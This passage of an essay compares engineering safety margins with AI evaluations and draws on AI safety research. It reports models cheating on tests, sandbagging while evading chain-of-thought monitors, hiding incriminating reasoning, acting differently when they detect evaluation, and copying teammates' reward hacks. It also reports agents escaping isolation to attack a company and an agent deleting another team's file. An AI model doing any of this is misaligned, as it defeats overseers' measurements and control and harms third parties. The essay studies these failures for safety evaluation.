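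The evaluator gets either a limit on how often one fixed model fails in a way the grader can detect, on inputs from one stated source, or a guarantee that one answer survives changes of a stated size. Within those terms, the margin is at least as well founded as most margins in a building code, but the testing budget limits its size. A limit of 1 in 1,000 on wrong pharmacy labels takes 3,000 tests without a failure, which is feasible. A limit of one in a billion on help with a biological weapon would take 3 billion. Kaur takes 100,000 independent trials as a practical ceiling and concludes that, for harms too rare to detect in that many trials, evaluators should look for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for bigger benchmarks.

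## Where AI systems break the assumptions behind a margin

Engineers can trust the margin on a wire rope because they know how it fails, can measure how close it is to failing, can test matching samples until they break, and can limit its load. They can also expect a slightly worse rope to be only slightly weaker. Each of these conditions is in doubt for AI systems, though much more for some systems than for others. A model that checks pharmacy labels may meet most of them, while an agent that works alone for a week with internet access may meet none.

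### Failures that nobody had listed

Engineers can only leave a margin against a failure mode they have thought of. Leveson (2003), in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*, describes an American missile silo with a lift that raised fuelled missiles to the surface for firing. Its designers had balanced the lift for raising missiles but forgot that in a test, the unfired missile has to come back down with its fuel on board. On the first attempt, the mechanism held until the last five feet, then the missile dropped and destroyed the silo. Doubling the lift's capacity for raising missiles would not have revealed the problem with lowering them.

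An AI agent has far more ways to do a job than a lift has, and testers keep finding new ones by accident. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models by asking them to break into simulated computer systems and find a hidden string of characters. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that a set-up mistake once made a test impossible to solve. The model then ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. In a larger incident in July 2026, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged over 70,000 messages on an unapproved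 bulletin board.

Incidents in cybersecurity evaluations led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to the system card, or safety document, that it published with Claude Fable 5.1. Aircraft engineers also learn from incidents, an approach Leveson calls "fly-fix-fly". It works well for airliners because their basic design changes slowly, so the last decade's accidents remain a good guide. It worked badly for early ballistic missiles, which used a lot of new technology. Four of the 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos within 18 months, and the US Air Force turned to methods that could find hazards before any accident happened.

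### Readings that stop tracking the danger

The quantity testers measure also has to show how close a system is to failing. A capability test may not show this if the model cheats, because a model that finds the answer by a forbidden route gets the same score as one that solves the problem. AISI reads transcripts by hand to correct for this, and every model it checked had tried to cheat in some runs. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, based on 475 runs each. With that many runs, the differences among the three OpenAI models could be due to chance.

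Testers cannot rely on models to report their own cheating. When AISI asked models about it, the models described it as wrong less than half the time and did not consistently admit to it. Their written reasoning, or chain of thought, often did not mention the cheating either. AISI used another AI model to search the transcripts and treats the resulting counts as lower limits because that model misses some cases.

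A monitor's reading can also change while the behaviour stays the same. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The card also reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than Sol and is less likely to write anything incriminating in it. If a monitor caught 80% of one model's misbehaviour and 40% of the next model's, the flags would halve even if both models misbehaved equally often. OpenAI has other evidence from a new suite of tests that Astra is better aligned, so the improvement is probably at least partly real, but the number of flags can't show how much of it is real.

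### Specimens that react to the test

A steel bar behaves the same way in a testing machine as in a bridge, but an AI model may behave differently in testing than in deployment if it can tell the two apart. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. It could make a model behave better than usual in a test because somebody is watching, or worse because nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

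*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 models could tell evaluations from real use, using 413 transcripts of evaluations and 333 of real use, including coding sessions and chats. Each model read the transcripts and answered up to five questions about each one, such as whether the request seemed to come from a real need or from someone writing a test. Li and colleagues chose the questions separately for each model, because a set that worked well for one could work poorly for another. The score, AUROC, is how often a model rated a randomly chosen evaluation as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1.0. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three closed-source families, the newest model scored highest.

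An earlier study by Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) used 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and nine models. Li and colleagues report that its best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. The two sets of scores are not directly comparable. Li and colleagues also found that every judging model rated transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use, whatever the task, so the mix of transcripts affects the result.

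System cards contain evidence that models remark, unprompted, that they might be in a test. According to Li and colleagues, the share of tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this rose from 20% to 80% during training. In 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 did it significantly more than earlier models, and described Claude Mythos 5's awareness of being tested as significant and not always put into words. For Claude Mythos Preview, the company looked for signs of this awareness in the model's internal activations and found them in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of that model's card.

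How much a model's ability to tell tests from real use matters to a margin depends on how the model uses it. In a bad case, a model misbehaves only in situations it rates as more genuine than the median case of real use. If its ratings of tests and of real use follow two bell curves of equal width, the AUROC determines what share of tests will trigger the misbehavior.

| AUROC | Real uses in which the model might misbehave | Tests in which it might misbehave | How far tests understate the rate |
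|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 50% | 16% | 3 times |
| 0.89 | 50% | 4% | 12 times |
| 0.95 | 50% | 1% | 50 times |

The safety factor needed depends on how well the model can tell tests from real use and on how sure it must be that a use is real before it misbehaves. An evaluator who could be sure of the first two rows might add a factor of 3 or 12. At an AUROC of 0.89, a model that misbehaved only in the 10% of real uses that looked most genuine would misbehave about 80 times less often in tests. If the model could tell the two apart perfectly, no factor would be enough, and even a million clean tests would provide no evidence about its behavior in real use.

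Nobody has shown that released models follow such a policy. Li and colleagues measured whether models can tell the difference when asked, and deliberately did not study whether the models act on it. They regard their scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. The scores are such a limit only if the model answers honestly, which neither they nor earlier researchers have tested.

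A model could also hide what it can do by deliberately underperforming, which is known as sandbagging. This undermines a safety buffer because the buffer depends on a measurement of the model's full capability. If a developer sets an alert at 40% and a model that could solve 60% of the tasks deliberately fails half of those, it scores 30% and does not trigger the alert. Running more tasks would not correct the error, because it would only make the estimate of the 30% more precise.

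The strongest recent evidence comes from OpenAI, which instructed Astra to underperform in evaluations without being caught by monitors that read its chain of thought. Astra succeeded, and in some sabotage tasks it also sometimes evaded the monitors. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and it stresses that the model was mostly following instructions. The tests therefore show that Astra can sandbag, but not whether it is inclined to. An engineer would still want to know if a material could appear weaker in tests than it is. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods that go beyond reading the chain of thought.

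### Every new model is a new material

Copies of one model have identical parameters, so they are more alike than any two steel bars, but that similarity need not extend to the next version. A steelmaker who changes an alloy slightly usually gets a slightly different steel, and engineers can use a century of records to estimate the difference. Leveson notes that when aircraft makers introduced new technology, such as computerised controls and cockpit displays, accident rates on those aircraft rose and pilots began to make different kinds of mistake.

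The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, shows how much AI models differ. One of its benchmarks tests 20 models and measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal explains that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

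| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The highest cheating rate is 78 times the lowest. A structural engineer would handle that much scatter by using a characteristic value, here the rate that 95% of models do not exceed. Nineteen of the 20 models cheated in at most 50.9% of runs, so the characteristic value for an untested frontier model would be about 51%, which would be almost useless to a designer.

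Knowing the developer narrows the range, but not by enough. OpenAI and Anthropic models have the seven lowest rates. But Anthropic's rate fell by more than two-thirds from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, and the rates for Google's two Gemini 4 models in the table, which Gray Swan reported on six days apart, differ by more than a factor of 2. Knowing how capable a model is doesn't help much either. AISI found no clear trend between capability and cheating in its own tests, and concluded that the details of training matter a lot.

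The remedy is to test each model as if it were a new material, which costs much less for software than for steel. The results are still imprecise, however. Faisal gives a confidence interval for Opus 5.5 of 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate on these scenarios could be nearly twice the published one. An average can also obscure a high rate in a single scenario. A model that cheated in 20% of runs of one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8%, the same as the best model on the list, but a company whose work resembled that one scenario could expect a rate closer to 20%.

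### Loads chosen by an opponent

Attackers look for a model's weakest point, so its average behaviour is a poor guide to how well it will resist them. A lock with six wheels of ten digits each has a million possible combinations, and a tester who made 10,000 random tries would probably never open it. A thief who can feel when each wheel clicks into place needs at most 60 tries. The tester's result is accurate for random guessing, but it puts no limit on how quickly the thief can open the lock.

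Attackers of AI models also learn from each response. The networking company Cisco tested 15 models, first with single harmful requests and then with conversations in which the attacker kept adapting. Claude Opus 4.5 complied with 2.19% of the single requests and GPT-5.4 with 2.74%, so a buyer might have thought them equally resistant. In the conversations, the rates rose to 11.16% and 24.68%. No single multiplier would have predicted both increases. Two of the other models became more vulnerable by over 54 percentage points, and three became less vulnerable.

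An attacker who learns nothing from failed attempts can still succeed by trying often enough. In a Gray Swan contest in November 2026, 0.3% of attempts broke through the safeguards of the most resistant model, and 11.4% broke through those of the least resistant. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of success after 6 attempts against the least resistant model, or after about 230 against the most resistant. After 1,000 attempts against the most resistant model, the chance would be about 95%.

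The same reasoning applies to OpenAI's figures for prompt injection, in which somebody plants instructions in material that an agent will read. Astra resisted 99.79% of automated attacks, up from 96.23%, so about 18 times fewer succeeded. That is a large improvement for ordinary users, but a determined attacker whose attempts are independent still has an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 330 attempts, up from about 18.

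Evaluators can respond by stating capacity as a function of the attacker's effort. For long conversations, OpenAI reports a worst-case success rate for each number of attempts, n, and counts the model as successful only if it withstands all n. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to break each of four models reliably. The estimates differed more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no general method that worked against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol for less than an estimated $14,000.

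One team found no attack that cost less than $14,000. If the attackers a developer worries about would spend no more than $1,000, that looks like a safety factor of 14, but a better team might find a cheaper attack. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can limit the load, much as a sign limits the weight of lorries on a bridge. It can block accounts after repeated attempts, or train the model to be more cautious with users flagged as high risk, as OpenAI has done with Astra. Neither measure is available once a developer has published a model's parameters, because attackers can then make as many attempts as their own computers allow.

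### Copies that fail together

Engineers often make systems more reliable by adding redundancy. If three reviewers each misjudge 5% of cases independently and the majority decides, the error rate drops to 0.7%. It stays at 5% if the reviewers are copies of one model that misjudge the same cases. Developers build some randomness into a model's answers, so repeated runs vary somewhat and real copies fall between these extremes, but randomness doesn't supply knowledge that all the copies lack.

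Leveson described the same problem in nuclear power stations. A serious release of radiation requires several barriers to fail, and engineers treated these failures as statistically independent because the barriers worked on different physical principles. Replacing physical devices with software undermines that assumption, since one faulty program could disable several barriers at once. Leveson says this concern slowed the industry's adoption of computers.

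AI agents that work together can also pass failures on to each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. The agents worked on tasks with an automated check and could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Of the agents told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, although agents of the same kind rarely cheated alone. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

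The comparison within the networks could partly reflect neighbours facing similar conditions, so the experiments that changed only the label on a cheat are better evidence of cause. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled as accepted, and most copied one labelled as rejected. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. A second reviewer therefore protects less than it seems to if other agents can still read the rejected work. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem with an empty record (70%, compared with 32% of agents that had seen only an empty record).

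Measuring the margin on one agent at a time would have missed most of this. Using models from different developers might restore some independence, but those models probably share flaws too, because developers train them on much of the same text with similar methods.

### Sudden abilities or sudden scores

Behaviour also has to change gradually beyond the tested range, or a small step past the last test can use up the whole margin. Scores sometimes jump sharply from one model to the next, and the scoring method can be part of the reason. If a task takes 50 steps and one wrong step spoils the result, the success rate can jump even when each new model steadily halves the number of mistakes per step.

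| Chance of a mistake at each step | Chance of completing all 50 steps |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 8% |
| 2.5% | 28% |
| 1.25% | 53% |
| 0.6% | 73% |

Someone looking only at completed tasks would see a useless model, then a poor one, and two models later a fairly competent one. But the number of mistakes per step fell steadily throughout, and anyone tracking it could have forecast the later results.

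The improvement from one AI model to the next can look exceptional or ordinary depending on which tasks the testers choose. OpenAI compared GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on two benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which measure whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The score rose from 78.5% to 100% on ExploitBench and from 30.3% to 42.4% on ExploitGym. Failures therefore disappeared on the first benchmark and fell by about a sixth on the second.

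*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, by Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, also provides direct evidence of gradual change. It examined the internal activations of 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters and found that evaluation awareness followed a power law, meaning each doubling of model size changed it by the same proportion. A developer could use such a curve to forecast evaluation awareness in the next model, though frontier models are probably well outside the range studied.

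The sudden jumps in completed tasks are still sudden jumps in danger, because an attack on a computer system either works or doesn't. The scoring argument shows that testers can see a jump coming if they measure the right thing, as with the petrol engine, where they have to measure spark energy rather than power. For a model, they have to know which steps a dangerous task requires and be able to score each one, and they may be unable to do either for an ability that nobody expected.

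Misbehaviour can also change abruptly, and the scoring method explains less of the change. In a test that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases, and Astra in none. OpenAI was working on the problem, so this fall is not evidence of an unpredictable jump with scale. OpenAI cautions that seeing no failures in a test does not establish reliability in other settings, and that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests can show.

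Large changes are more worrying when they come from variables that nobody thinks of as scale. Cisco found that switching on one model's reasoning mode was associated with a drop of nearly 45 percentage points in successful attacks over long conversations. Users of the same model with different settings may therefore have very different margins without knowing it. In Vaid's experiments, the decisive variable was whether an agent had seen one example of cheating. A developer that watches for sudden changes only as training computation grows would miss both of these effects.

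### Byrnes on high-reliability engineering

Steven Byrnes argues in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* that these difficulties have a common root. Byrnes, now an AI safety researcher, worked from 2015 to 2021 as a physicist at an engineering firm, where his colleagues built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and a sensor for the Parker Solar Probe that had to work in the sun's outer atmosphere on its first visit. He was replying to Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who thought it a serious mistake for people worried about AI catastrophe to reject the safety practices of other engineering fields. Achiam wanted long written specifications with acceptable error tolerances for each use.

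In Byrnes's account, a team building something that must not fail starts with a specification of what it should do in every situation that matters. The team also knows the environment, including temperatures, vibrations and possible adversaries, and understands the device well enough to predict its performance from the properties of its parts. The team runs tests to check those predictions. If a part survives the vibration test but shakes twice as much as the model predicted, the team has found something it doesn't understand. Feynman objected to the O-ring argument on similar grounds, since the rings had held on earlier flights but had eroded unexpectedly.

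Byrnes then imagines an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do what the most capable people do, that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. Nobody could have written a specification for Bezos in 1994 that covered running a cloud computing business, because no such business existed. The AI would be valuable for doing things its owners had not thought of. Its environment would be just as hard to describe, because it would include other AIs and a world that they were changing. Nobody understands AI deeply enough to predict from tests in a safe laboratory how it would behave in that environment.

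Byrnes still thinks the engineers' practices are the minimum for a system that has to work the first time, as the solar sensor did. AIs that could seize power irreversibly would have to behave well the first time they had the chance. He admits that he doesn't know how to apply the practices to them, and he suspects that the specification would have to describe the AI's motives rather than its actions.

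Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, agree with part of this from a safety engineering perspective. They criticise developers who argue that a model is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong with it. They point out that aircraft are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, rather than because the aircraft didn't crash in tests. But they are more hopeful than Byrnes that safety engineering methods can transfer to AI, and they want developers to identify hazards before training, change the training in response, and keep revising the safety argument until they retire the model.

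### Narrow tasks and forbidden outcomes

One reader replied to Byrnes that engineers could start with a single response from a language model, rather than with an AI that runs a company. They could make that response withstand certain kinds of attack 99.99% of the time, then build larger systems from such parts. Byrnes accepts that this is possible, but compares it to a car that drives perfectly on a dry, warm indoor track at under 10 kilometres an hour. The car is reliable, meaning that it does a specific thing in a specific situation, but it may not be robust enough to cope with high speed in cold rain. The difference between the track and the road is a distribution shift, and Byrnes holds that track tests can justify a conclusion about the road only if engineers understand the car deeply enough.

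Both views are right, but about different uses of AI. A pharmacy that gives a model labels from one supplier, and checks new suppliers before adding them, keeps the model within the conditions it was tested in. It can therefore rely on counting test results, without a theory of how the model works. An agent with a week's work and an internet connection will meet situations that no tester sampled. The remaining disagreement is about how much future AI use will be as narrow as the pharmacy's.

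Another reply is that engineers can specify only what must not happen. The reader who made it pointed to Leveson's later methods, which list unwanted outcomes and the system states in which they could occur. If lightning must not strike a device, for example, its designers treat "outdoors in a thunderstorm" as a state to prevent and need not describe everything else the device does. Byrnes had anticipated a version of this reply. He argues that a clever AI that obeys the letter of a list of prohibitions will find gaps in it, however long the list is. A single instruction not to do bad things would be enough for an AI that obeys the spirit, but nobody knows how to build an AI that reliably follows either the letter or the spirit.

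His answer is strongest where the prohibition depends on the AI's own obedience, and weaker where people can enforce the prohibition from outside, for example by giving an agent no means of moving money. External enforcement can still fail, as it did in the July incident when the agents escaped their isolation. Such a barrier has a limited capacity, so someone has to test it against the most capable agent it will hold.

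A reader with experience of large computer systems suggested redundancy. If 99.9% of the AIs in a data centre behave well, they could watch the others, much as institutions manage unreliable people. Vaid's results are evidence against the simplest version, in which the agents share a workspace. Redundancy might still work if the reviewers never see one another's work, as long as copies of the same model don't all miss the same problems.

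The remaining objection is that AI improves in steps, so developers can test each version and correct mistakes before the next. Byrnes replies with the old fear that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. If ignition had a threshold, testing bombs at one-tenth and then two-tenths of the planned size would give no reassurance about the full-size one. Small steps do give warning of failures that grow gradually, such as a rising rate of cheating, so the comparison is unfair for those. It fits better for an AI that would misbehave only once it could get away with it for good, because no earlier version would have had that opportunity in a test. Developers could delay that opportunity by requiring human approval for every irreversible action. Byrnes doubts that they will, because an AI that can run a company for years without asking anyone would be worth too much money.

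## What knowledge of a model's internals adds to a margin

Test results don't show a failure that has never occurred, but whatever would cause it is already somewhere in the model's parameters. Researchers who study those parameters hope to support margins that testing alone cannot. How much they need to know about them depends on what the margin has to cover.

### Three levels of knowledge

Suppose a pharmacy's model gets at most one label in 5,000 wrong. The pharmacy could have up to three levels of knowledge about it:

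1. Input-output records. It has the test labels and the model's answers, which give the error rate.
2. Failure modes. It knows that nearly all the errors involve two drugs with similar names.
3. Internal computation. It knows that the model tells such drugs apart by their first five letters and ignores the rest.

The records apply only to more labels from the same source. If the pharmacy takes on a new supplier, someone who knows the failure mode can find similar names in the new catalogue and test the model on them, while someone who knows the computation can list the pairs that will cause errors before running any test.

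A new AI model has no long record of failures to show how it fails, and studying its computation is one way to make up for that. The resulting account of how the model works can be useful even if it is very incomplete. The pharmacy needs to know how its model tells drug names apart, but not how it writes sentences. However, the account has to include the part that matters for safety, and the account of how the drug worked in the TGN1412 trial left that part out.

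### Outputs too rare to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared ways to estimate the probability of outputs that random testing would almost never show. They used small language models with one, two or four layers, and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top choice for the next word on random text from a given source. The true probabilities lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. To find them, Wu and Hilton ran the models on more than 4 billion inputs from each of eight sources, which is feasible only because the models are tiny. Even with that many inputs, a one-in-a-billion token would appear only about four times.

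They tried two kinds of method. The first, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the rare output, then corrects the estimate for how much more common the search made them. Suppose one input in a million produces the output. If the search makes such inputs 10,000 times as common, one sample in 100 will produce it, and the estimator counts each of those samples as one ten-thousandth of an occurrence.

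Activation extrapolation records a network's activations (the numbers it computes internally) on ordinary inputs and estimates how often they would combine to give the rare output. One version, called QLD, splits each recorded state into a part that favours the target token and a remainder. It then pairs each of these parts with every remainder, so a thousand recorded states give a million combinations.

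Wu and Hilton scored each estimate q of a true probability p with a loss that is zero for a perfect estimate and punishes low estimates more than high ones:

loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The table gives average losses on the four-layer model. The last two columns convert each loss into a constant error that would produce it.

| Method | Average loss | Equivalent to estimates all too low by | Equivalent to estimates all too high by |
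|---|---|---|---|
| The same guess for every token | 2.62 | 5.3 times | 36 times |
| Activation extrapolation (QLD) | 2.16 | 4.7 times | 23 times |
| Importance sampling, weaker version | 1.92 | 4.4 times | 18 times |
| Importance sampling, stronger version | 1.48 | 3.8 times | 11 times |

Importance sampling did best. It uses the network's gradients, which measure how a small change in the input changes the output, but the evaluator doesn't have to interpret them. So evaluators can benefit from access to a model's internals without understanding them.

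The scores also overstate how well all the methods would work in practice, because Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to known true probabilities, which a real evaluator would not have. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without this adjustment. Importance sampling often failed to find any input that produced the rarest tokens and so estimated their probability as zero. No safety factor can correct that error, because any multiple of zero is zero. QLD's estimates were too high, especially for the rarest tokens.

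Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. It starts with many internal states, keeps those closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats. A one-in-a-billion event could take nine steps, each with a probability of one in ten. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method beat all the earlier ones on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, QLD did better.

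A developer setting a margin has reason to overestimate a risk rather than underestimate it, just as engineers prefer a pessimistic figure for the strength of steel. But the developer also needs to know that the estimate will consistently err in that direction. Parulekar and Liu's method badly underestimated the probability of some tokens on one kind of text, and they traced this to their assumption about the tails of the distribution of internal states. An arbitrary choice of distribution therefore affects measurements inside a network too.

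Angell and colleagues worked with larger models, estimating how often they give harmful answers. Their method changes a model's activations so that it gives such answers often, then reweights the results to estimate how often the original model would. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) extends the method to agents and reports that it needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain testing at probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method needs some examples of the failure to start from.

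Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, get a similar saving by blending a model's next-word scores with those of a version that has had less safety training. They measure the failure rate at blends where failures are common and extend the trend to the finished model. This requires a second model, but doesn't require interpreting either model's internals.

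Savings of this size matter for some margins. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million by plain testing takes 3 million tests without a failure. A thirtyfold saving would bring that down to 100,000, which Kaur treats as a practical ceiling. For a rate of one in a billion, the same saving would still leave 100 million tests. These methods also replace a statistical bound with an estimate that depends on a trend or a reweighting, so 100,000 tests using them do not provide quite the same assurance as 3 million plain tests.

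### Suppressing a model's awareness of being tested

Developers can also use internals to check whether a model behaves differently because it recognises a test. They give the model pairs of prompts that differ mainly in whether the situation looks like a test, and record its activations on each. The average difference between the two sets of activations is called a steering vector. The developers then rerun the safety test while subtracting this vector from the model's activations, which should make the model treat the situation less like a test, and compare the results with the original ones.

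Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and the results depended on which vector it used. According to *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, one vector stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested, without changing how often it misbehaved. Another pushed the rate of misbehaviour up to 8%. Without knowing how often the model misbehaved in real use, nobody could tell which result was closer to the true rate.

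In the same paper, Hua and colleagues (2026) tested steering on a model whose behavior in deployment they knew, because they had trained it to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) more often in evaluations than in deployment. Steering made the model write code in evaluations as it did in deployment. They built the steering vector from the original model, before this training, so a developer could make such a vector without first knowing what a model does differently in tests. But the habit was harmless and deliberately trained, and one that a model acquired on its own might not respond to steering in the same way.

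A successful intervention would let a developer measure how much to correct a margin. Suppose a developer can tolerate misbehaviour in 5% of tasks, and a model misbehaves in 20 of 10,000 tests, or 0.2%, so the safety factor is 25. When the developer suppresses the model's awareness of the test, the model misbehaves in 120 of 10,000 tests, or 1.2%, and the factor falls to about 4.

Part of that rise may come from damage to the model, because changing activations can make it worse at everything. Developers can check this by adding a random vector of the same size to the activations, as Anthropic has done. If the random vector alone raises misbehaviour to 0.5%, suppressing awareness probably accounts for a factor of about 2.4 instead of 6. A cautious developer would still use the 1.2% until the difference had a better explanation.

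The correction may also be incomplete, because the vector could remove the model's tendency to mention a test without removing whatever it uses to recognise one. The corrected rate applies only to the scenarios that the developer reran, and these may differ from real use even if the model no longer treats them as tests.

Later system cards report readings of a model's awareness of being tested more often than they measure the effect of that awareness. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how, in early 2026, Anthropic suppressed Claude Mythos Preview's internal representations of being tested and studied what happened. Anthropic's September account of its work on Claude Mythos 5.1's internals describes readings but no interventions.

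In November, Anthropic reported that an AI judge scored Claude Mythos 5.2 at 6 or more out of 10 for evaluation awareness in 43% of transcripts from its main behavioural audit, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic defines such a score to mean that the readings connect the awareness to a concrete choice the model made. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema objects that the company says almost nothing about whether the awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much.

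Suppose an audit finds misbehaviour in 2% of transcripts, and the model's awareness of being tested shapes its choices in 43%. If the model would have misbehaved in all of that 43% without the awareness, the true rate could be as high as 45%. If awareness caused all the misbehaviour, for instance because the model thought nothing it did was real, the true rate could be zero. Both extremes are very unlikely, but only measuring the effect of awareness can narrow the range.

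The effect can go either way. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared the decisions of six OpenAI models in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. The tests gave agents long tasks in which they came across warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six models did worse in the tests, so the tests overstated the danger. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose had a large effect, whose direction depended on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong. The gap between tests and real use was widest for the models that most often wrote down a wrong guess about the purpose.

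In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by contrast, peralice (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% when one sentence at the start of a task told it that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. That sentence also hints at the benchmark's purpose. Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

Both studies changed only what the models read. This is easier than steering, but it can only add a belief, and Fable 5.2 may have suspected a test even without the extra sentence. If so, the 34% is already too low. With steering, researchers can at least try to remove that suspicion.

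Removing a single idea of "being tested" may not be enough, though. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* reports an experiment on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, using a vector for the difference between being graded by software and being graded by a person. Steering the model towards software grading made its behaviour worse. A developer who suppressed awareness of safety tests would learn little about this effect, which could matter in real use because agents often work on tasks that a program checks.

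### Does assurance require understanding?

People who think that knowledge of a model's internals adds to a margin point to conditions that no test can reproduce. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. No number of tests on today's inputs will reveal the failure, but testers who knew how the model used dates could find it now. Feynman, writing about rockets, and Byrnes, writing about AI, both say that engineers should be able to explain a device's behaviour before relying on it in conditions they haven't tested. Amodei argues that without such knowledge, developers can find ways around a model's safeguards only by trial and error, and cannot be sure they have found them all.

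Hilton's colleagues have also proposed a more ambitious idea, that for any procedure that estimates a model's behaviour by sampling, there is one that does at least as well by reasoning from the model's parameters. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) supports this for a simple kind of neural network. Its method calculates the average output from the parameters, without running the network on any inputs, and is substantially more efficient than sampling. But the parameters in those networks are random, as they are before training. Training creates the dependencies between parameters that matter for a model's behaviour, and nobody can yet describe these for a large model. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed policy limits that would also require an understanding of models.

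Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, doubt that researchers will ever get such an account by working upwards from a network's smallest parts, because they see AI models as complex systems whose behaviour may have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They also say that years of work on this approach had given little insight into how models behave, and they cite Google DeepMind's decision in March 2025 to give lower priority to sparse autoencoders, its leading method for breaking activations down into parts with a recognisable meaning. They would rather study the patterns of activity across a network that correspond to ideas such as honesty, much as a psychologist can study memory without tracing every neuron.

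Later work mostly supports their preference. Steering vectors work at the level they recommend, and a developer can make one without knowing which parts of the network compute what. The results on random networks suggest that the bottom-up approach is still far from working on a frontier model. However, the two vectors that gave conflicting results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 show a drawback of working at a higher level. Researchers who don't know how the model uses what a vector changes have to check the vectors against known behaviour, and they have no known behaviour to check against in the cases they care about most.

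Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, takes a position between the two. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, he argues that no current line of research, whether on internals or behaviour, will produce highly reliable ways to check a superintelligent system. He objects that people who dismiss behavioural tests for their flaws often don't hold interpretability to the same standard. He would combine several imperfect methods so that each might catch what the others miss.

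In December 2025, Nanda wrote in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team had accordingly moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models and towards methods it could check on current models. He gave Anthropic's steering of Claude Sonnet as one example, because the simple method had worked better than more complex ones.

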